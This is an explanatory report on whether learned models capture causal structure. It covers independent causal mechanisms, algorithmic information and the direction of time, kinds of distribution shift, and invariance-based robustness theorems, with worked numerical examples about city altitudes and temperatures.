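# Time direction and independent mechanisms as tests for causal structure in learned models

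## The question and the concepts it needs

Causal inference studies how to work out from data which quantities in a system affect which others. Machine learning usually has the narrower aim of fitting a function to examples of inputs and outputs so that it can predict the output for a new input. Causal inference becomes relevant to machine learning when people use a trained neural network under conditions that differ from its training conditions. A regularity in the training data may come from a lasting mechanism (air gets colder with height, so high cities are cold), or it may be a correlation that held only where and when the data were collected. Predictions based on the mechanism should stay accurate under the new conditions, but those based on such a correlation may not.

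Cause and effect leave different traces in data, and so do past and future. Statisticians and computer scientists have used these asymmetries to infer the direction of causation, or of time, from recordings alone. Researchers have more recently asked whether the same asymmetries can reveal which kind of regularity a network has learned, and the answer is much less settled.

### What test accuracy leaves open

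Developers usually check a network with a held-out test, in which they train it on a random part of the data and count its errors on the rest. Both parts come from the same distribution, so a feature that correlates with the right answer throughout the data helps the network in the test just as it did in training.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn markings around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was real evidence. The doctors may have used information that the photographs did not show, and a network would have to use the ink to get the best possible score on those photographs. But in the clinic, the network is meant to help doctors form their judgement, before they have drawn any markings.

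In the ink case, using the shortcut raises a model's score on the test set. D'Amour and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different failure, underspecification, in which many predictors score equally well on held-out data and the training procedure returns one of them for reasons as arbitrary as the random seed. They trained sets of such predictors for tasks in vision, medical imaging, language and health records, tested them on data that departed from the training distribution in specific ways, and found that the predictors in a set behaved differently from one another.

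*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration. It uses images of three coloured digits in which ink hue tracks the digit's size, so a rule based on shape and a rule based on hue agree on every image. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the experimenters edited single digits, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, as often as the hue rule did.

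They also proved that, for systems of binary variables, more data of the same kind need not help. Among all the models that fit the observations perfectly, two disagree most often about what experiments would show. Whatever rule a learner uses to pick a model, there is a possible truth under which its expected error rate on experiments is at least half the rate at which those two disagree. The bound depends on which configurations of the variables occur in the data, not on how often. If some configurations arise only when someone intervenes, and they affect the outcome of some experiment, the bound stays above zero however large the sample.

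Very high accuracy does not change this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer (the network design behind most language models) on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions of held-out orbits had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that reproduced its outputs. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one of them, the force depended on a cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

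Held-out accuracy can still help predict how well a model will do on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared many image models and found that, for several changes of dataset, accuracy on the new distribution rose nearly linearly with accuracy on the original one. It also found clear counterexamples. Even where the trend holds, all the models could be using the same shortcut to some degree.

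### Two ways to write one distribution

Stating the problem exactly takes some probability. Suppose a table lists the altitude *a* and the average yearly temperature *t* of many cities. The *joint distribution* P(a, t) gives the frequency of each combination. The *marginal distributions* P(a) and P(t) describe each quantity with the other ignored. The *conditional distribution* P(t | a) describes the temperatures found among cities at a given altitude, and P(a | t) the altitudes found among cities at a given temperature. By the rules of probability the joint distribution splits in two ways:

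P(a, t) = P(a) P(t | a) = P(t) P(a | t).

In *Elements of Causal Inference*, Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017) use these cities to show how the two products differ. Lifting the ground under a city by a thousand metres would make the city colder, but building an enormous heating system around it would warm it without changing its altitude. So altitude acts on temperature, and P(t | a) summarises a physical process, involving pressure and winds, that operates regardless of where people chose to settle. Austrians and Swiss may have founded their cities at different heights, which makes P(a) differ between the countries, but P(t | a) can be the same in both. No corresponding process turns temperatures into altitudes, and P(a | t) will generally differ between the countries.

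In a hypothetical example, two countries have cities that are either high or low in altitude and either cold or warm. Altitude affects temperature in the same way in both countries, which differ only in how many of their cities are high.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cities that are high | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Share of high cities that are cold | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of low cities that are cold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
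| Share of cities that are cold | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Share of cold cities that are high | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Share of warm cities that are high | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The first three rows make up P(a) P(t | a), and only one of them differs between the countries. All of the last three, which make up P(t) P(a | t), differ. A rule from Country 1 that guesses "high" for every cold city is right 80% of the time there and 50% of the time in the other country, although the atmosphere is the same in both.

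Peters and colleagues call their example idealised and expect that people can construct counterexamples. Norway, for instance, is much further north than Austria, so the two countries would have different P(t | a) unless the conditional included latitude as a second cause.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the cities it is altitude → temperature. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe the model behind such a graph as a set of assignments, one per variable: each variable equals some function of its direct causes and of a noise term that stands for everything left out. When the noise terms are independent of one another, the joint distribution splits into

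P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ).

This is the *causal factorization*. Each factor is a *mechanism*, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. If a variable has no causes in the graph, its factor is its marginal distribution. Many other factorizations of the same distribution are mathematically valid, but their factors mix several mechanisms, as P(a | t) mixes physics with settlement history.

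An *intervention* replaces one of the assignments, for instance by fixing a variable at a chosen value, and leaves the others as they were, so only one factor in the factorization changes. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a garden hose: turning it on wets the ground but does not change how rain wets the ground. The notation do(T = t) means that someone has set T to t rather than just observed that value. In Country 1, a city observed to be cold has a 0.8 probability of being high. If an engineer makes a city cold, the probability that it is high is 0.5, the same as for any other city, because cooling a place does not raise its altitude.

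The difference between observing a variable and setting it matters whenever a prediction guides an action. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a bodily trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B and the trait share a common cause. Switching off gene A therefore lowers the trait, but switching off gene B leaves it unchanged. A statistical model based only on the correlations would predict the same result for both experiments and be wrong about one of them.

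### Why direction needs a further assumption

Someone using the table of cities had to know from physics which of the two products was the causal one. Data on two variables from a single country could not have shown this, because both products equal the same joint distribution and so fit any sample equally well.

Peters and colleagues prove that any two real-valued variables can be written in the form "effect = function of cause and independent noise" in either direction, so the form alone cannot identify the true one. To generate y from x, they order the values of y that occur with each x, draw a noise value between 0 and 1 at random, independently of x, and output the y at that point in the ordering. If x is a city's altitude and y its temperature, then at 1,000 metres a noise value of 0.5 gives the median temperature of cities at that altitude, and 0.9 gives a temperature that only a tenth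 of them exceed. The result has exactly the same joint distribution as the original variables. The same procedure works with the variables swapped, starting from a temperature and drawing an altitude.

Two variables may also be correlated because a third causes both. Countries with more storks have more births, and Schölkopf and colleagues note that "storks bring babies", "babies attract storks" and "economic development drives both" allow the same set of joint distributions. With three or more variables, patterns of conditional independence rule out some causal graphs but can't distinguish between all of them. For example, the chain X → Y → Z and its reversal both imply that X and Z are independent given Y.

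Identifying causal structure requires information or assumptions from outside the joint distribution. The information can come from an experiment, or from data collected in several environments (countries, hospitals, years) where one factor of the distribution stays fixed while the other changes. The alternative is to assume something about what mechanisms are like. One such assumption limits the form of the function from cause to effect. Additive noise models, for example, require that noise is only added to the function's output. Another is the principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM), under which a system's mechanisms do not influence one another and knowing one gives no information about the others.

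### Kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data the model is used on. In this report, x is the model's input and y is its target.

- In *covariate shift* P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a vision model with daytime training images that has to work at night.
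- In *label shift* P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. In the eye-screening project of *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images*, about 21% of the internal test images showed normal eyes, against 51% of the cases in the clinic (other things went wrong there too, so this is only the label-shift part of the gap).
- In a *change of mechanism* the distribution of an effect given its causes is itself different, as when a city installs the giant heating system and its altitude no longer predicts its temperature in the old way.

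The first two definitions depend on which variable is the model's input and which is its output, not on which causes the other. The same change can therefore fit both definitions. If the share of high-altitude cities drops from 50% to 20%, this is covariate shift for a model that predicts temperature from altitude and label shift for a model that predicts altitude from temperature.

Many writers call the remaining case "concept shift", which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines as a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays fixed. This is a change of mechanism only if x contains the causes of y. In the table, the share of cold cities that are high fell from 0.80 to 0.50 although the physics stayed the same, so a changed P(y | x) is not by itself evidence that any process in the world works differently. Schölkopf and colleagues instead describe shifts using the causal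 factorization and count the distributions of root causes as mechanisms, so every shift is a change in at least one factor.

### Three senses of "captured causal structure"

The claim that a network has captured causal structure can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest sense is that the network is a *causal predictor*, meaning that its predictions use only the direct causes of the target. A network that computes a city's temperature from its altitude qualifies, but one that computes it from the number of ski lifts does not, and a subsidy for ski lifts would make its predictions wrong. In many tasks, though, none of the inputs causes the target. Peters and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. If a writer receives a digit and draws it, the label causes the image. If the writer picks a digit, draws it and notes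 it down, an intention causes both. The pixels don't cause the label in either case, just as the look of a skin lesion doesn't cause the cancer. For such tasks, one can ask at most that the network rely on effects of the target whose mechanisms are stable.

A more demanding sense requires the network's *internal parts* to match separate mechanisms in the world. Schölkopf and colleagues hope for networks built from such modules because, if one mechanism changed, one module could be retrained and the rest reused. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) summarises causal abstraction, a formal way to test for a match. A researcher proposes a causal model, pairs its variables with patterns of activity inside the network, swaps those patterns between inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed model implies.

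A simpler technique is the linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of internal activations reproduces some quantity. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, applied it to transformers trained on planetary orbits, after changing the training set-up of Vafa and colleagues. When the network was given the last 100 positions, probes recovered the parameters of the orbital ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.9. When it was given only two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by prediction error would have meant discarding the one that encoded the mechanism.

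Probe results need careful interpretation. The researcher has to know in advance which quantity to look for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also points out that finding a meaningful "feature" in a network's activations does not commit interpretability researchers to a matching factor in the process that generated the data.

The third sense concerns *answers to interventions*. The model gives the right distribution for y when someone sets x, and not just when someone observes it. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a class of neural models flexible enough to represent any causal system over discrete variables, including the outcome of every intervention. It proves that fitting such a model perfectly to passively collected data almost never determines its answers about interventions. The exceptions form a set of measure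 zero, meaning that a system drawn at random has probability zero of being one of them. A fitted model may still answer correctly, but only because of assumptions built into it, data from experiments, or luck.

Even in simple cases, a model can be causal in one sense but not in another. A regression of temperature on altitude is a causal predictor, and if nothing else affects both variables, it also correctly predicts how raising a city would change its temperature, but it has no separate parts for air pressure and wind. A printed table of experimental results gives the outcome of every intervention it lists, but no part of it corresponds to a mechanism.

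## Why a mechanism should carry no information about its input

The two countries in the table of cities had different P(a) but the same P(t | a). The principle of independent causal mechanisms (ICM) generalises this. As Schölkopf and colleagues state it, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that neither influence nor carry information about one another. With only two variables, the modules are P(cause) and P(effect | cause).

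Saying that mechanisms don't influence each other means that someone can alter one, such as P(a), and leave the others as they were. They also don't inform each other if knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another. For example, a complete account of how air cools with height would not help anyone guess where the Austrians built their towns. Peters and colleagues point out that the claim about information applies even to a single data set in which no mechanism has changed. This claim is more ambitious because, if it's true, data from one country might be enough to find the causal direction.

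In both claims, the supposed independence is between the distribution of altitudes and the rule that turns an altitude into a temperature. Altitude and temperature themselves depend strongly on each other.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with an optical illusion, the Beuchet chair, in which separate objects look like a single chair from one viewpoint. People see a chair because the visual system treats the viewpoint as unrelated to the arrangement of the objects, and an unrelated viewpoint would almost never line them up into a chair. The assumption fails here because somebody arranged the objects with that viewpoint in mind.

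### Shared information without probabilities

A single data set contains one P(cause) and one P(effect | cause), and neither is a random variable, so the usual definition of statistical independence doesn't apply to them. Algorithmic information theory has another definition, based on Kolmogorov complexity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(s) of a string of zeros and ones is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record.

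The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. It is the number of bits saved by compressing the strings together instead of separately. For two copies of the same million coin flips it is about a million, and for two separate records it is about zero. It also equals K(x) − K(x | y*), the number of bits that the description of x shrinks when y*, the shortest program for y, is available. These equalities hold up to a constant that does not grow with the length of the strings.

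Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, treat P(cause) and P(effect | cause) as strings, for instance as tables of frequencies after someone has sorted the measurements into fine bins. The claim about information then becomes

I(P(cause) : P(effect | cause)) = 0, up to a constant.

The motivation is a broader assumption that algorithmic dependence in nature always has a causal explanation. If two long texts share many passages, one author copied from the other or both copied from a third. By the same reasoning, if a mechanism and the distribution of its inputs compress better together than separately, some causal process must have connected them.

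The equality need not hold for the other factorization, because P(effect) and P(cause | effect) are both computed from P(cause) and P(effect | cause). Janzing and colleagues give an example in which an effect y equals a multiple of its cause x plus independent noise. In this case, a differential equation gives the curvature of log p(y) from p(x | y), so P(cause | effect) determines P(effect) except for one number.

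No program can compute K for every string. Finding a program that outputs a string shows that K is at most that program's length. Showing that no shorter program exists would require running all the shorter ones, but some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Mutual information is even harder to estimate because it adds and subtracts several such quantities, so upper bounds on each of them don't give a bound on the total.

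Practical methods therefore use substitutes. Some allow only simple functions from cause to effect and test which direction fits the data better. Others replace K with the number of bits needed to encode the data using a chosen family of statistical models. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, use such a measure, the negative log-likelihood, to compare how well learning systems compress their observations. For deterministic relations, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest using the correlation between the slope of the function and the density of the cause. In physics, the ordinary Boltzmann entropy can estimate K for systems of many particles.

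Each substitute adds its own assumption, so when a method gets a direction wrong, the error may come from the substitute rather than the principle. The constant also matters in practice, because a smooth bell curve takes only a few numbers to describe. It can therefore share few bits with anything, and requiring the shared information to be "zero up to a constant" excludes very little.

### Why complexity cannot fall

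Janzing and colleagues apply the same idea to physics, treating a system's initial state as the cause and its law of motion as the mechanism. They postulate that if the initial state s was prepared without knowledge of the law, then s and the law share no algorithmic information. From this they prove a version of the second law of thermodynamics in which K replaces entropy, a substitution the physicist Charles Bennett had proposed in 1982.

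Suppose the system has finitely many states and the law D is one-to-one, so that no two states lead to the same successor. D(s) is the state that follows from s, and D* is the shortest description of the law. The proof has three steps, each of which holds up to a constant:

1. K(s) = K(s | D*). The difference between the two sides is I(s : D), which the postulate sets to zero.
2. K(s | D*) = K(D(s) | D*). Someone who knows the law can compute D(s) from s and, because the law is one-to-one, s from D(s). A program for one state thus becomes a program for the other with a fixed number of extra instructions.
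3. K(D(s) | D*) ≤ K(D(s)). A program can ignore the description of the law, so having it available never makes the shortest program longer.

Together these give K(s) ≤ K(D(s)), so the complexity of the state cannot fall. Both assumptions are necessary. For example, a law that sent every state to an empty box would not be one-to-one, and would destroy almost all complexity in one step.

One example is a gas on a grid of n × m cells, each of which is empty or holds a particle. If the particles fill a block of k × l cells in one corner, describing the state takes little more than k and l, or about log₂ k + log₂ l bits. On a 100 × 100 grid with the left half full, that is about 12 bits, while a typical scattered arrangement of the same particles takes nearly 10,000. Under the theorem, the block can scatter, but a scattered state can gather into a block only if it shares information with the law.

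Running the law D backwards turns the scattered state into the block. But the scattered state is not independent of the reversed law, because D produced it. Anyone who knows D can describe the state in about 12 bits by naming the block it came from. So the direction of time in the theorem comes entirely from assuming independence at the beginning and not at the end.

The theorem also explains less of thermodynamics than the gas example might suggest. The initial state and the law D together determine the final state, so complexity can rise by at most K(D). If D consists of t repetitions of a simple rule, K(D) is about log₂ t bits, or about 20 bits after a million steps, even if the gas looks fully mixed by then. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is weak. The large increases that physicists measure come from describing the gas coarsely, for example by its density in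 each region, or from not knowing its exact state.

Janzing and colleagues apply the same reasoning to statistics. They consider many copies of a system that obey the same law, each with its own starting state and surroundings. The frequencies of the starting states make up P(cause), while the law and the frequencies of the surroundings determine P(effect | cause). If the list of starting states is independent of the law and the surroundings, the two distributions are also independent. This is because a short program computes each distribution from its own inputs, and such a computation cannot create shared information.

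They illustrate this with particles that fly at an uneven wall and bounce back. The positions at which the particles cross a line contain information about the wall on the way out, but not on the way in. The outgoing positions are typically less evenly spread than the incoming ones, so their Shannon entropy, a measure of spread, is lower. An observer who recorded only positions and expected entropy to rise with time would get the order of events wrong, but the algorithmic criterion gets it right.

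The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had linked causation to the direction of time much earlier, in *The Direction of Time* (1956). His common cause principle holds that if two variables are statistically dependent, then either one causes the other or a third variable causes both, and the two become independent once the value of that common cause is known. With a common effect, two independent causes become dependent once the value of the effect is known. Rain and the use of a garden hose may be independent, but if the lawn is wet, learning that it didn't rain makes it likely that someone used the hose. Reichenbach argued that this difference arises from the time direction of mixing processes. His asymmetry requires three variables, whereas algorithmic independence can distinguish cause from effect with two.

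Part of Reichenbach's principle can be stated without mentioning time. In *Flagpoles anyone?*, the philosopher James Woodward (2022) formulates this part as the assumption that variables with no causal connection are statistically independent. For example, waves from many unrelated sources could by chance meet at one point as a single coherent wave, but this should be very rare because it would take coordination among the sources.

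### Changes that affect few mechanisms

Schölkopf and colleagues add the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis to the view that every distribution shift is a change in at least one mechanism. The hypothesis is that small changes usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorization but many factors of any other, as in the table of cities. They trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention.

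This hypothesis does not follow from the ICM principle. Suppose a medical model has ten mechanisms, and moving it to another country changes each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The mechanisms don't influence one another, yet about nine of them change. Sparsity is therefore a separate claim about how often many mechanisms change at once, and the words "small" and "usually" make it hard to refute with a single case. Where it holds, the factorization in which the fewest factors change is probably the causal one, and a model built from the causal factors should have less to relearn after a shift. Researchers have tested the second prediction by measuring how fast models adapt.

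### What several environments reveal

Data from several environments also allow a statistical definition of "do not inform", without Kolmogorov complexity. It starts from *exchangeable* data, whose joint probability stays the same when the observations are reordered. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) explains exchangeability with two urns. A coin flip selects one urn, and someone draws balls from it with replacement, without revealing which urn it is. Suppose 90% of the balls are black in one urn and 10% in the other. The first ball is black with probability 0.5. If it is black, the second is black with probability 0.82, because the first draw is evidence about which urn was selected. So the draws are not independent, even though their order doesn't matter.

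Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that every infinite exchangeable sequence of binary variables has this structure: there is a hidden parameter θ, like the choice of urn, and the observations are independent once θ is known. Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, extended the theorem to pairs (X, Y). They require that the sequence of pairs is exchangeable and that, for every n,

Y₁, …, Yₙ are independent of Xₙ₊₁ given X₁, …, Xₙ.

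Their example is a hospital where a patient's symptom causes the doctor's diagnosis. For someone who already knows this patient's symptom, the symptom of another patient is no help in predicting the diagnosis. Under these two conditions there are two hidden parameters, θ and ψ, which are statistically independent and satisfy

P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

Here μ and ν are the probability distributions of θ and ψ. In each environment, θ fixes the distribution of the cause and ψ fixes the mechanism. Because θ and ψ are independent, knowing how common a symptom is at one hospital doesn't help predict how its doctors make diagnoses. Guo and colleagues also prove a version for any number of variables, with one independent parameter per mechanism.

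The causal direction is identifiable because the condition can be checked in data. Suppose someone picks one of the two countries in the table at random, without saying which, and draws two cities from it. If the second city is high, it is cold with probability 0.8, whatever the altitude of the first. If the second city is cold, it is high with probability 0.71 when the first city is also cold and 0.66 when the first is warm, because a cold first city is evidence for the country with more mountains. The first city therefore helps only when predicting the cause, altitude, from the effect, temperature.

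The difference in this example is only five percentage points, which suggests why the method needs so many environments. Guo and colleagues simulated between 100 and 4,000 environments with two observations each, and the share of correctly inferred directions converged to 100%. They used 10,000 environments to recover complete graphs for three variables and 100,000 for four. These simulations satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, so they show that the procedure works when mechanisms vary independently, but not whether real mechanisms vary that way.

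Other limits come from the theorem itself. If nothing varies between environments, the data are independent draws from one distribution, and the direction is again undetermined. The method also assumes no hidden common causes. The proofs cover only variables with finitely many categories, and the extension to continuous variables is a conjecture.

Later work has built on this result. *Do Finetti* (2024) shows that the same kind of data determine the sizes of causal effects as well as the graph. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) extends the approach to learning the hidden variables. Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that real cause-effect data are usually exchangeable but not independent, because the mechanism and the distribution of hidden variables are uncertain.

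### Mechanisms that fit their inputs

Peters and colleagues acknowledge that some systems violate the ICM principle because design or evolution has tuned their mechanisms to one another. Such systems are common. Dittrich and Kinne cite measurements of motion-sensitive neurons in blowflies, which under natural conditions transmit up to about 90% of the information they theoretically could. A neuron can get that close to the theoretical maximum only if its response suits the stimuli that flies encounter.

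An idealised neuron shows how badly this can mislead. Let x be the strength of a stimulus, and let the neuron's response f(x), on a scale from 0 to 1, equal the share of natural stimuli that are weaker than x. This neuron uses every level of response equally often, which is efficient. But the slope of f at each x equals the density of stimuli there, so anyone who knows f also knows the distribution of its input. In the opposite direction, the responses are uniformly distributed, so their distribution contains no information about the function from response to stimulus. A method that selects the direction with independent factors would wrongly identify the response as the cause of the stimulus.

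Engineers also create dependence between a mechanism and its input when they design for known conditions. Builders in cold regions use thicker insulation, so the way indoor temperature responds to outdoor temperature carries information about the local climate.

Feedback is a further difficulty. A room's temperature controls its thermostat, and the thermostat controls the temperature through the heater. After one cycle, each mechanism's input carries information about that mechanism's earlier output. Peters and colleagues answer that feedback loops disappear at a fine enough time scale, where each moment causes the next. This is correct, but it helps only when the data are that fine. With hourly averages the loop remains, and Peters and colleagues note that a cyclic model may not determine a joint distribution.

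Selective sampling can make the wrong direction look causal. Suppose a data set includes all the warm cities in Country 1 from the table but only a quarter of the cold ones, because weather stations in cold places often break down. The atmosphere and the cities themselves are unchanged.

| | All cities | Selected cities |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cities that are high | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Share of high cities that are cold | 0.80 | 0.50 |
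| Share of low cities that are cold | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Share of cities that are cold | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Share of cold cities that are high | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of warm cities that are high | 0.20 | 0.20 |

All three numbers in P(a) P(t | a) have changed, but only one in P(t) P(a | t) has. By the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, temperature should cause altitude.

Defenders of the principle can reply that the system's boundary is in the wrong place in these cases. Peters and colleagues make this argument about a beam of particles that scatters off an object. Normally the particles carry information about the object only after they hit it. But if someone aimed each incoming particle so that they all flew off in parallel, the incoming beam would contain that information. They answer that only a person or machine with information about the object's shape could do this, so the aiming belongs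 to the mechanism, and the true initial state is the state before the aiming. Similarly, one could count evolution as part of the system that contains the fly's neuron, and add the broken weather stations to the causal graph as a separate variable.

This reply is consistent, but it makes the principle harder to use, because the principle now holds for systems described together with enough of their history, and a typical data set has two columns and no history. Peters and colleagues concede a related problem for interventions. Several changes made at once may happen to be coordinated. One may hope that "natural" interventions are not, but identifying the natural ones requires knowing the causal structure, which the method was supposed to find.

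Woodward defends a more modest view. He thinks causation depends on whether the relation between cause and effect would continue to hold if someone intervened on the cause. The absence of shared information between a mechanism and its input is a sign that it would, though perhaps a fallible one. The two are connected because intervening on a cause requires a way of setting it that is separate from the process by which it acts, and separate processes have no obvious reason to match. He regards such independence as an empirical feature that many systems have but that is not guaranteed. He also cites the physicist Eugene Wigner, who found it surprising that laws of nature and initial conditions can be separated so cleanly.

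Woodward also claims that independence relations are part of the basis for causal direction in the world, not only evidence for it. Elliott and Lange dispute this in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*. A flagpole's height and the sun's angle together determine the length of its shadow, and the two are normally independent. Suppose someone blows up flagpoles over the course of a day and, by coincidence, the pole heights that observers measure end up correlated with the sun's angle. Height and angle are then no longer statistically independent, but the poles still cast the shadows. Elliott and Lange conclude that causal direction does not depend on such statistics, even if they are excellent evidence for it.

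Their example concerns independence between two causes. They allow that the same objection may not work against independence between a law and the conditions it applies to, which is closer to the ICM principle. They also ask why these independence relations hold in our world at all, if they are not part of what causation is. Janzing and colleagues give a partial answer in the condition attached to their postulate, that whatever prepared the input had no information about the mechanism. This condition is plainly false for an evolved sense organ. It is fairly safe to assume for altitude and temperature, though people may avoid founding cities where it is too cold.

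## Proofs that link robustness to causal structure

Researchers expect predictions based on a lasting mechanism to survive distribution shifts, and they have turned this expectation into theorems about worst-case error. They have also proved, in the opposite direction, that a system that does well under enough different shifts must have learned a causal model. The two sets of theorems define "doing well" differently, and a causal predictor can meet one definition while failing the other.

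### Why the causes give the lowest worst-case error

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider a target Y and features x in several environments. They call a subset S of the features *invariant* if P(Y | x_S), the distribution of the target given only those features, is the same in every environment. Let f_S be the predictor that returns the average of Y for the given values of x_S. They prove that for every continuous function f of all the features,

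worst case of E[(Y − f_S(x))²] ≤ worst case of E[(Y − f(x))²].

The worst case covers every distribution that has the same P(Y | x_S) as the training data and meets a technical condition. The features outside S may relate to Y in any way.

The proof compares f_S with any rival predictor f. For any distribution Q in this class, there is a second distribution that keeps Q's joint distribution of x_S and Y but draws the remaining features independently of both. It also belongs to the class, because P(Y | x_S) is unchanged. Under this second distribution, the remaining features carry no information about Y, so f's error is at least as large as f_S's. The error of f_S is the same as under Q, because f_S uses only x_S. Therefore, f's worst-case error over the class is at least as large as f_S's.

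The theorem is about invariant features, and causes come in through a further argument. The direct causes of Y form an invariant set if three conditions hold:

- The features include all the direct causes of Y.
- No hidden variable affects both Y and those causes.
- The environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, so the mechanism of Y is the same everywhere, including in environments nobody has seen yet.

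Training data can show whether P(Y | x_S) has been stable so far, but not whether it will stay stable. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be proved about unseen environments without assuming this kind of continued stability.

A hidden common cause can break invariance even when the mechanism of Y stays the same. Suppose Y = X₁ + H and X₁ = H + E, where H is hidden, has variance 1 and is independent of E. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ has slope 1.5 if E has variance 1, and slope 1.25 if E has variance 3. So changing how X₁ is generated also changes P(Y | X₁). Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* that their method, which searches for invariant features, cannot find the mechanism in such cases.

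### Mild and strong shifts in a worked example

A guarantee about the worst case says little about ordinary cases. Let

Y = X₁ + N and X₂ = Y + M,

so that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, which could be a noisy measurement of Y. All variables have mean zero, X₁, N and M are independent, Var(X₁) = Var(N) = 1 and Var(M) = 0.25. The causal predictor outputs X₁ and has a mean squared error of 1, the variance of N. The best linear predictor from both features is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, and its error is only 0.2.

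Now suppose the variance of M changes to v after training. The two-feature predictor is off by 0.2N − 0.8M, so its error is 0.04 + 0.64v. The error stays below 1 until v reaches 1.5, six times the original value.

| Change after training | Error of causal predictor | Error of two-feature predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 |
| Var(M) rises to 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Var(M) rises to 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Var(M) rises to 4 | 1 | 2.6 |
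| X₂ = −Y + M | 1 | 5.96 |
| Y = −X₁ + N | 5 | 0.36 |

The causal predictor is better only if the measurement gets much worse or changes its meaning, as in the fifth row. In the last row, the mechanism of Y has changed, and the causal predictor does far worse than the other predictor because X₂ still measures Y.

The choice therefore depends on which changes someone expects and how large they are. Suppose X₂ = cY + M, and the coefficient c varies across future environments with mean 1 and standard deviation s. The two-feature predictor has an average error of 0.2 + 1.28s², which is above 1 only if s is more than about 0.79. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related result for regression on pooled data from several environments. If such a coefficient varies around zero, the pooled regression never has a lower average error than the invariant predictor. If it varies around some other value,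 the invariant predictor is guaranteed to have a lower average error only when the variation is large enough.

If the mechanism of X₂ never changes, X₁ and X₂ together are also an invariant set, so by the theorem the two-feature predictor is preferable. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend using an effect of the target as a feature when the measuring device works the same way everywhere. The guarantee is also of little use when no input causes the target. With handwritten digits, for example, a causal predictor would have to ignore the image and give the same answer every time.

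### Searching for invariant features

The causal graph is usually unknown, but the theorem suggests a way to find the causes, which is to look for features whose relation to Y is stable across environments. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, does this for a list of candidate variables. For every subset S, it tests whether P(Y | x_S) is the same in all training environments, and it returns the variables that belong to every subset that passes:

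estimated causes = intersection of all S that pass the test.

If the assumptions hold, the set of true causes passes, so every variable in the intersection is a true cause, barring errors in the statistical tests. But the intersection may leave out some causes.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues test subsets in a similar way, by regressing Y on the features in S and checking whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. Their goal is prediction, so from the subsets that pass they select the one with the lowest error on validation data. In the worked example, the two methods can give different answers:

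| What differs between training environments | Subsets that pass | Invariant causal prediction returns | Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' method selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | No variables | X₁ and X₂ |
| Var(M) | Empty set; X₁ | No variables | X₁ |
| Var(X₁) | X₁; X₁ and X₂ | X₁ | X₁ and X₂ |
| Var(X₁) and Var(M) | X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |

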